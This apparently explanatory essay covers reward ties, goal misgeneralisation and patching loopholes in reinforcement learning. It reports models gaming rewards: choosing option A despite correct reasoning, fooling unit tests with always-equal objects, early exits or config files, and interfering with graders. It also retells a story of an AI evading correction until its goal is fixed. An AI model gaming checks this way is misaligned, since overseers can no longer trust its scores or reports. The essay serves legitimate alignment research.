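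*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) applies the formula to pass-or-fail rewards. As β approaches 0, the best policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. In an example with five possible answers, the reference model gives the three correct ones with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the limiting policy gives them with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A weak penalty therefore breaks ties much as the optimist's nudge does, except that it favours the policy closest to the reference model, which may or may not suit the designer.

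A real network may be unable to represent the limiting policy. Dymetman compares two imperfect substitutes. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the reference odds among the correct answers. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of the time. If β is below about 0.06, the other substitute scores higher, even though the reference model gave the third answer less often than the second answer. Weakening the penalty to gain accuracy can therefore make the reference odds a poor forecast of which correct answer the network will favor.

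### How training enlarges a head start

Some developers leave out the penalty altogether. The agent's choice between tied policies then depends on how training proceeds.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simplified learner that chooses among fixed policies and gradually adjusts the weight it gives to each. When G and B both earn the highest reward,

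rate of change of ln(P(G)/P(B)) = (P(G) − P(B)) × (highest reward − average reward)

The policy that starts out more likely therefore increases its lead for as long as the agent sometimes does something worse than both. Suppose the agent begins by playing G 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, each for a reward of 1, and fails the rest of the time for a reward of 0. The odds of G against B start at 4 to 1, then reach about 10 to 1 when the failure rate has fallen to 10% and about 30 to 1 when it has fallen to 1%. If B had started at 40% and G at 10%, the odds would shift toward B by the same amounts, to the designer's detriment.

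In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) reach a similar conclusion and add that equal probabilities are unstable, because random variation in the samples soon puts one outcome ahead. They tested this on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. An agent trained with a standard method put most of its probability on one region, despite a bonus for varied behaviour. When they divided each outcome's reward by how often it occurred, the agent spread its probability across all four.

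An agent may also earn more on average from one method than from another, even if the designer rewards correct answers from both equally. If a language model reaches the right answer 95% of the time with one method and 90% with another, the first earns 0.05 more on average. With β = 0.01, that difference multiplies the odds of choosing the first method over the second by about 150. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that a fixed penalty cannot stop a model from concentrating on one strategy if that strategy's lead in average reward is large enough relative to β. Their result does not cover exact ties, but agents that make mistakes may rarely face them.

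### Solving the problem or choosing option A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. A model could earn the reward by solving each problem or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options in random order.

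Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26% to 94%. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. When the researchers trained it on the same questions with the options shuffled, it got about 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

Some models chose A even after working out the right answer. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, and then answered A. A language model judge found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice in about 66% of that model's test answers. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked only for the correct final number in the reasoning.

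The two policies tie only for a model that never makes a mistake, so this case supports the pessimist less clearly than it seems to. A model that solves 82% of the problems can raise its average reward for correctness from 0.82 to 1 by always choosing A. The larger Qwen2.5 models may have kept solving the problems because they had less to gain, although Mishra and colleagues caution that size alone does not determine which models take the shortcut. For the weaker models, the experiment is better evidence that training finds a small advantage the designer overlooked than evidence of how agents break exact ties.

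### Goals that training does not tell apart

Policies earn exactly the same reward when they act alike throughout training and differ only in situations that training leaves out. The first section treated such differences as harmless, but they can become harmful when the designer deploys the agent somewhere new.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation. In such an environment, an agent can earn the full reward in training and competently pursue the wrong goal elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, but most of its training mazes do not distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching a particular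 corner. Some trained agents scored well in those mazes but still headed for the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured such choices on a larger scale. They trained agents to reach a single object in a maze, such as a red cross, for a reward of 1. Going to crosses and going to red things therefore earned the same reward in training. They then put two objects in each maze and ran every agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs.

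The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the comparisons held out for testing, a single score for each object, fitted to the other three quarters of an agent's pairs, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. A designer who wanted red objects would have got the right behaviour from the second agent but not the first, although the reward was equally ambiguous in both cases.

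Image-recognition networks of this kind tend to pick up shape more readily than colour. That bias is unrelated to the designer's interests, so it could help or harm the designer.

Brown and Young also trained some agents on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. They then built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. Its error was 0.151 with the full history, 0.153 when it ignored the order of the stages and 0.204 when it ignored the first stage, compared with 0.368 for a random guess. They used one type of network and did only one training run per agent, so the results may not carry over to language models.

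### An agent with a leftover aim

A preference that persists from earlier training can break later ties. Suppose the agent in the running example once earned rewards for finishing quickly, and that B takes two steps while G takes ten. It now maximises

R(y) + εV(y)

where V measures speed and ε is small. With a bonus of exactly 1, G and B earn the same reward, so the agent plays B every time and the designer gets 0. A hostile agent would do the same, but this one gives no weight to the designer's payoff and has no wish to lower it.

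When only two policies are tied, any preference for the one that is worse for the designer produces the worst case. But an agent choosing among a thousand tied policies would pick the worst one only by chance if its preferences were unrelated to the designer's interests. Some preferences, however, regularly conflict with what designers want. For instance, an agent that prefers to save effort will tend to choose the least careful of several policies that pass the same test.

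A margin protects the designer if the agent values it more than the leftover aim. If finishing quickly is worth 0.05 units of reward to the agent, a bonus of 1.06 is enough to make it play G.

Language models can acquire such aims from documents used before the final stages of training. Researchers at Anthropic gave one model documents that explained a set of cheese preferences in terms of affordability, and gave another model documents that explained the same preferences in terms of pro-American values. They then trained both models on the same conversations, which expressed those preferences but left the reason for them open. Afterwards, each model applied the value from its own documents to other questions.

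Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how strong this effect is. Their models acted as dispatchers who choose one of five ships for a trade route. Some models first read 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, while others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then learned from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The researchers also replaced 2% of the examples (164) with cases that favoured the opposite motive.

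| Earlier documents | Behaviour measured | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the opposite motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | follows the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | maximises profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column of results supports the idea that an agent's earlier aims determine which of several equally rewarded policies it chooses. The second shows that little was needed to override those aims. This is encouraging for a designer who can supply a few examples that favour the wanted behaviour, but a few mistaken examples could do as much damage.

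These models learned by copying examples rather than by earning rewards, so Baines and colleagues repeated the test with reinforcement learning on another model. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when that model learned from examples, but by only 8 when it learned from rewards without writing out its reasoning. After reinforcement learning, every version favoured profit, including one given only unrelated documents. This may be partly because picking the cheapest ship is simpler than applying a seven-clause charter. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway.

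### Weak penalties, strong search and opposed aims

The optimist's forecast is most plausible when the reference model already behaves well and the penalty keeps the agent close to it. If the reference model uses an exploit once for every million times it does what the designer wants, and both earn exactly the same reward, the trained agent should keep that ratio.

The protection is weaker if the exploit earns slightly more. It becomes as likely as the wanted policy when its lead reaches β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β:

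| β | Lead that makes the exploit as likely as the wanted policy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.138 |
| 0.001 | 0.0138 |

An agent that pursues reward harder, because its penalty is weaker, can therefore use the exploit often even when the mistake in the reward is smaller. An agent that searches more widely also finds more exploits. If it found ten thousand and used each one once for every million uses of the wanted policy, it would use some exploit about once for every hundred uses of the wanted policy, even if none of the exploits earned more reward.

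The pessimistic forecast is most plausible when the agent's aims oppose the designer's and the agent can work out which tied policy does the most damage. An attacker who gains from a defender's losses is one example. Such an agent looks for the policy that is worst for the designer, however many policies tie, so the pessimistic value is a prediction of the designer's payoff as well as a guaranteed minimum.

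The designer cannot tell from training rewards which kind of agent they have, because tied policies earn the same reward. Asking the agent may not help either. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, the two models endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, though one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. The difference appeared only when the researchers gave them choices in which following the charter meant picking a less profitable ship.

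## Ties and the nearest unblocked strategy

A designer who wants to break a tie has to know which policies are tied. In the running example, the designer knows about exploit B and can work out that a bonus above 1 beats it. But an agent that searches widely may find exploits the designer has never considered, and some may closely resemble ones the designer has already ruled out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what happens when a policy X scores highest and the designer adds a penalty meant to rule it out. The agent moves to the highest-scoring policy that escapes the penalty, which may be the one most like X.

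### One drug at a time

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As the programmers give it more computing power, it considers more options, including giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points for this. The AI switches to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it turns to inventing one that isn't on the list. They penalise forcing any mind-altering drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people choose to take it. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish and seems safe. Later, when the programmers can no longer change its goal, it finds a way to make human brains produce large amounts of their own opiates.

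The programmers in the story have the advantage of seeing each bad plan before the AI carries it out, and they can change its goal until almost the end. Each patch stops the AI from planning whatever they have just penalised. But the original goal still gives a high score to any method of drugging people, and as the AI becomes more capable, it can use methods that the programmers did not consider when they wrote the penalties.

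Yudkowsky gives three conditions under which designers should expect an agent to turn to the nearest unblocked strategy. First, the agent must search for whatever scores well, so that its reason for choosing a forbidden option also applies to similar ones. Second, the options must be too varied for the designer to list all the similar ones. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every chemical or trick that might replace heroin. Third, the designer must be unable to define success exactly. Chess doesn't meet this condition, because a program can recognise checkmate. Its programmers therefore don't need to keep patching its goal, even though chess is too complicated for people to recognise every winning move.

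Success is hard to define partly because a simple word can cover something complicated. The molecules we call "poisonous", for example, have no short chemical description. Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of the outcomes people consider bad, so a few forbidden examples will not define them. He adds that people often behave like the AI in his story. When a new law bans a profitable practice, businesses often adopt a similar one that barely complies.

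### A second exploit

The running example now includes B′, a variant of B that earns the agent 2.9 and is also worth nothing to the designer. The designer sets the bonus on G to zero, so G earns the agent 2. The designer then tries to discourage B by subtracting a penalty from B's reward. Penalties cost the designer nothing, so G is worth the full 10 to the designer.

| Penalty on B | Penalty on B′ | B earns | B′ earns | G earns | Agent plays | Designer gets |
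|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.9 | 2 | B | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2 | B or B′ | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 1.99 | 2.9 | 2 | B′ | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | B, B′ or G | 0 to 10 |
| 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2 | G | 10 |

A penalty of exactly 0.1 on B creates a tie between B and B′. The tie is harmless because the designer gets 0 either way. With any larger penalty, the agent plays B′. No penalty on B makes the agent play G, because B′ earns 0.9 more than G.

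A designer who knew only about B would calculate that a penalty of 1 makes B and G equal, and that 1.01 makes the agent strictly prefer G. This designer would expect to get 10 even in the worst case, but would actually get 0.

Once the designer discovers B′ and penalises it too, ties become a problem again. G is a best response only if the penalty on B is at least 1 and the penalty on B′ is at least 0.9. At exactly these penalties, all three policies earn 2, and the designer's payoff depends on which one the agent picks. Adding 0.01 to each penalty breaks the tie in G's favour.

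If there are many variants, patching can go on for a long time without visible progress. Suppose ten exploits are worth 3, 2.9, 2.8 and so on down to 2.1, and the designer penalises them heavily, one at a time, as the agent uses them. The designer gets 0 after each of the first nine patches and 10 after the tenth.

The replacement tends to resemble the original because similar policies often earn similar rewards. Suppose the exploits lie along a line, and one at a distance d from B earns 3 − d. If the designer penalises every exploit closer to B than 0.3, the agent plays the one at exactly 0.3, which earns 2.7. G ties with the best remaining exploit, the one at exactly 1, only when the designer penalises every exploit closer than that. But if a quite different exploit earned 2.95, the agent would play that instead of the one at 0.3.

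### What the two problems share

In both problems, the reward fails to rank what the designer wants above a close alternative, so the agent may choose the alternative. At a bonus of exactly 1, the reward does not rank G above B. A large penalty on B puts G above B but leaves G below B′. The agent need not be hostile in either case, and it doesn't even need a leftover aim from earlier training to choose B′, since B′ earns the most reward.

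But an unblocked strategy usually earns strictly more reward than the policy the designer wants, so no tie-breaking rule helps. An agent that settled every tie in the designer's favour would still play B′, because 2.9 is more than 2. For any penalty on B alone, the optimistic and pessimistic values are both 0. Above a penalty of 0.1, the agent has exactly one best response, so there are no ties to break. Even a tie that the designer couldn't break would be more hopeful, because the agent might tend to break it by picking the policy the designer wants.

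The two problems also respond differently to small changes in reward. A change of 0.001 is enough to break the tie between G and B at a bonus of 1. With B heavily penalised, the designer could raise the reward for G by 0.4 and lower the reward for B′ by 0.4, and B′ would still earn 0.1 more than G. The optimist's argument that exact ties almost never occur by chance therefore doesn't apply to an unblocked strategy, which doesn't depend on any coincidence between rewards.

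### A margin over a list

A margin protects the designer against small mistakes about the policies it covers. Suppose the designer penalises B by 1.5 and B′ by 1.4. Both now earn 1.5, so G leads every known policy by 0.5. The agent then discovers another exploit, C, which earns r.

If r is below 2, C's reward is less than 0.5 above the best known rival's, and the agent still plays G. But G's lead has shrunk to 2 − r, so an agent that ignores differences smaller than 0.1 may play C once r is above 1.9. If r is exactly 2, C ties with G, and if r is above 2, the agent plays C.

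Widening G's margin over the listed policies B and B′ does not guarantee that G beats an unlisted policy such as C. If the designer penalised B and B′ by 100 each, G would be at least 99 ahead of every other policy on the list, but an unpenalised C worth 2.8 would still beat G by 0.8.

The guarantees in the earlier sections hold only for the policies in the designer's model. When Wu and colleagues compute bonuses for a grid, for example, their program accounts for every possible route. The program can miss an exploit only if the real agent can do something the grid leaves out.

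A bonus for G gives wider protection than a penalty on each exploit. With a bonus of 1.01 and no penalties, G earns 3.01 and beats every policy that earns less, including ones the designer has not thought of. The designer needs to know how much the best exploit earns, but does not need a list of exploits. This protection fails if the agent finds a policy that earns more than 3.01 or one that collects the bonus without being G, perhaps by imitating whatever the designer checks.

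Yudkowsky similarly concludes that AIs should work within categories of strategy that people have actively approved, rather than with every conceivable strategy not on a blacklist. An agent that could choose only approved policies would not play C, even if C earned 100. It also could not choose a new policy that was better for the designer than G until somebody approved it.

### Whether anyone would build such an agent

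Paul, a commenter on the article, accepts most of this reasoning but doubts that anyone will build such a system. He thinks maximising some quantity while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looks doomed for many other reasons too. He argues that if designers cannot define what they want, they need a system that does not maximise an explicit definition. He expects reasonable people to work on designs that are either sound or flawed in subtler ways.

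Yudkowsky replies that he and Paul may really disagree about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options. Paul had proposed "approval agents", which choose actions according to how highly a person would rate them. Yudkowsky bets that these agents would also maximise something once somebody worked out the design in more detail. He offers to revise the article to say that the problem comes from maximising in a rich domain where designers cannot specify their values exactly.

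Current practice is closer to the design that Paul dismisses than his objection suggests. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes the usual procedure in reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and edits the reward by hand to remove unwanted incentives. The problem can arise even if the agent does not represent its goal explicitly, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common and so can itself do the searching that Yudkowsky's first condition requires.

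### Learning the rule behind the patches

Designers may be able to avoid endless patches if the agent can work out what the patches have in common, as Stuart Armstrong proposes in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase while rushing to finish its work. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. When they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat the bans as examples of a general rule, in this case not to break vases. Even the first ban requires some learning, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any light.

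Armstrong hopes the same approach could cover much more. Given bans on breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people, an AI might infer that it should not imprison small children. He leaves open whether any set of examples would be rich enough for this, and how to prevent the AI from learning to manipulate the person who issues the bans.

Readers of the post disagreed about which rule an AI would learn. One argued that neural networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replied that the simplest pattern may be the wrong one. For example, if people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be simpler than anything they meant to teach.

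Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have built something similar for rewards. Their method starts from the designer's flawed reward and learns a correction g from people's choices between pairs of attempts at a task:

corrected reward = designer's reward + g

In each pair, one attempt usually comes from an agent trained on the current reward and the other from a safer reference policy. When a person prefers the attempt with the lower reward, the method could raise that attempt's reward or lower the other's. It favours lowering the other's, because most known exploits arise from rewards that are too high. Where the designer's reward already agrees with people's choices, the method is designed to leave it unchanged.

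In the three-policy example, suppose that B and B′ both skip a safety check. A person compares G with B and prefers G, and the method responds by subtracting 1.2 from the reward of any policy that skips the check. B now earns 1.8 and B′ earns 1.7, so a single comparison has ruled out both. An exploit that earns 2.8 without skipping the check would still earn more than G until somebody compared the two.

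On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method reached good performance with far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that a variant learns about as efficiently as an earlier method if the task is small and the true value of an attempt is a weighted sum of known features. The proof does not apply if an exploit does harm that those features don't measure.

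### What happens after the patch

An early case comes from Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval war game. The rules required each fleet to keep part of its tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers slowed these exchanges from 1982. Lenat wrote, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

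Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, measured how often a patched reward still had an exploit. They trained language models on open-ended medical tasks. Another model wrote each task and its rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points. An adversary then read the rubric and wrote an answer that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer did not outscore the exploit by at least 0.20, the model revised the rubric, using new criteria that favoured the honest answer, and the adversary tried again.

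One task was about collarbone injuries in adolescents. Its rubric gave credit for mentioning that it matters if a doctor misses a backward dislocation. The exploit scored 1.00 and the honest answer 0.47. The repaired rubric instead required the specific fact that about 30% of such dislocations press on structures in the chest.

While a model with 9 billion parameters was training, the adversary found a new exploit after the first patch in 247 of 293 cases, or 84%. Dai and colleagues also tracked 2,796 tasks whose rubrics they repaired before training on them:

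| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the exploit over the honest answer | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Tasks on which the honest answer scored higher | 0.1% | 33% |

The repairs removed almost all of the exploit's average lead, but a new exploit still matched or beat the honest answer on two thirds of the tasks. Only 22% of the tasks reached the required margin of 0.20. Even so, adding the adversary and its repairs to training raised the model's score from 0.506 to 0.533 on a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors.

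Dai and colleagues told the adversary to look for exploits, so the 84% figure measures how often an exploit existed, not how often ordinary training would have found one. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide evidence about ordinary training in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They rewarded a model for writing programs that passed a set of tests. The model could fool the tests by submitting an object that registers as equal to any correct answer, making the program quit early, or adding a settings file that interferes with the tests.

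When about 40% of the model's solutions were hacks, the researchers made three copies of it and blocked a different pair of tricks for each, without telling the copies. After 60 more training steps, each copy used its one remaining trick in 49 to 61% of its solutions, and that trick accounted for 85 to 91% of its hacks. Hacking was already rising before the patches, so the patches may not have caused the increase, but they didn't stop it.

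Another copy of the model trained on the full set of tests, which rewarded only correct programs. Its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When Beigi and colleagues restored the original reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Correcting the reward largely stopped the model from using the exploits, but it could quickly resume them.

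Larger penalties may do little if other exploits remain. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to propose strategies under simulated versions of real regulations. When they multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes that real institutions had later closed. In the three-policy example, raising the penalty on B from 1 to 20 leaves B′ at 2.9.

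In a longer test, Liu and colleagues turned each successful loophole into a new rule and gave no reward to strategies that broke it. Over 100 rounds in each of five settings, the model found 219 loopholes and the researchers' system added 198 rules. In the settings for drug patents and credit cards, the model kept the same trick and adapted it to the wording of the new rules. The patches had some effect, since the highest-scoring strategy appeared within the first 12 rounds in three of the five settings. All these results come from a simulator run by another language model, which may miss obstacles that a real airline or regulator would create.

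Patching can also succeed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a system that looks for ways to score highly on tests of AI agents without doing the tasks. They ran it on ten popular tests and had a coding agent patch the flaws it found. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten tests.

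Those four tests kept the agent well separated from the program that graded it. After three rounds of patching, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each of them, and none on two, though a stronger search might still find an exploit even on those two. On some of the other tests, the agent and the grader ran in the same process, so the agent had many ways to interfere with its own score. Wang and colleagues conclude that such tests need a new design, because patching the code cannot separate the agent from the grader.
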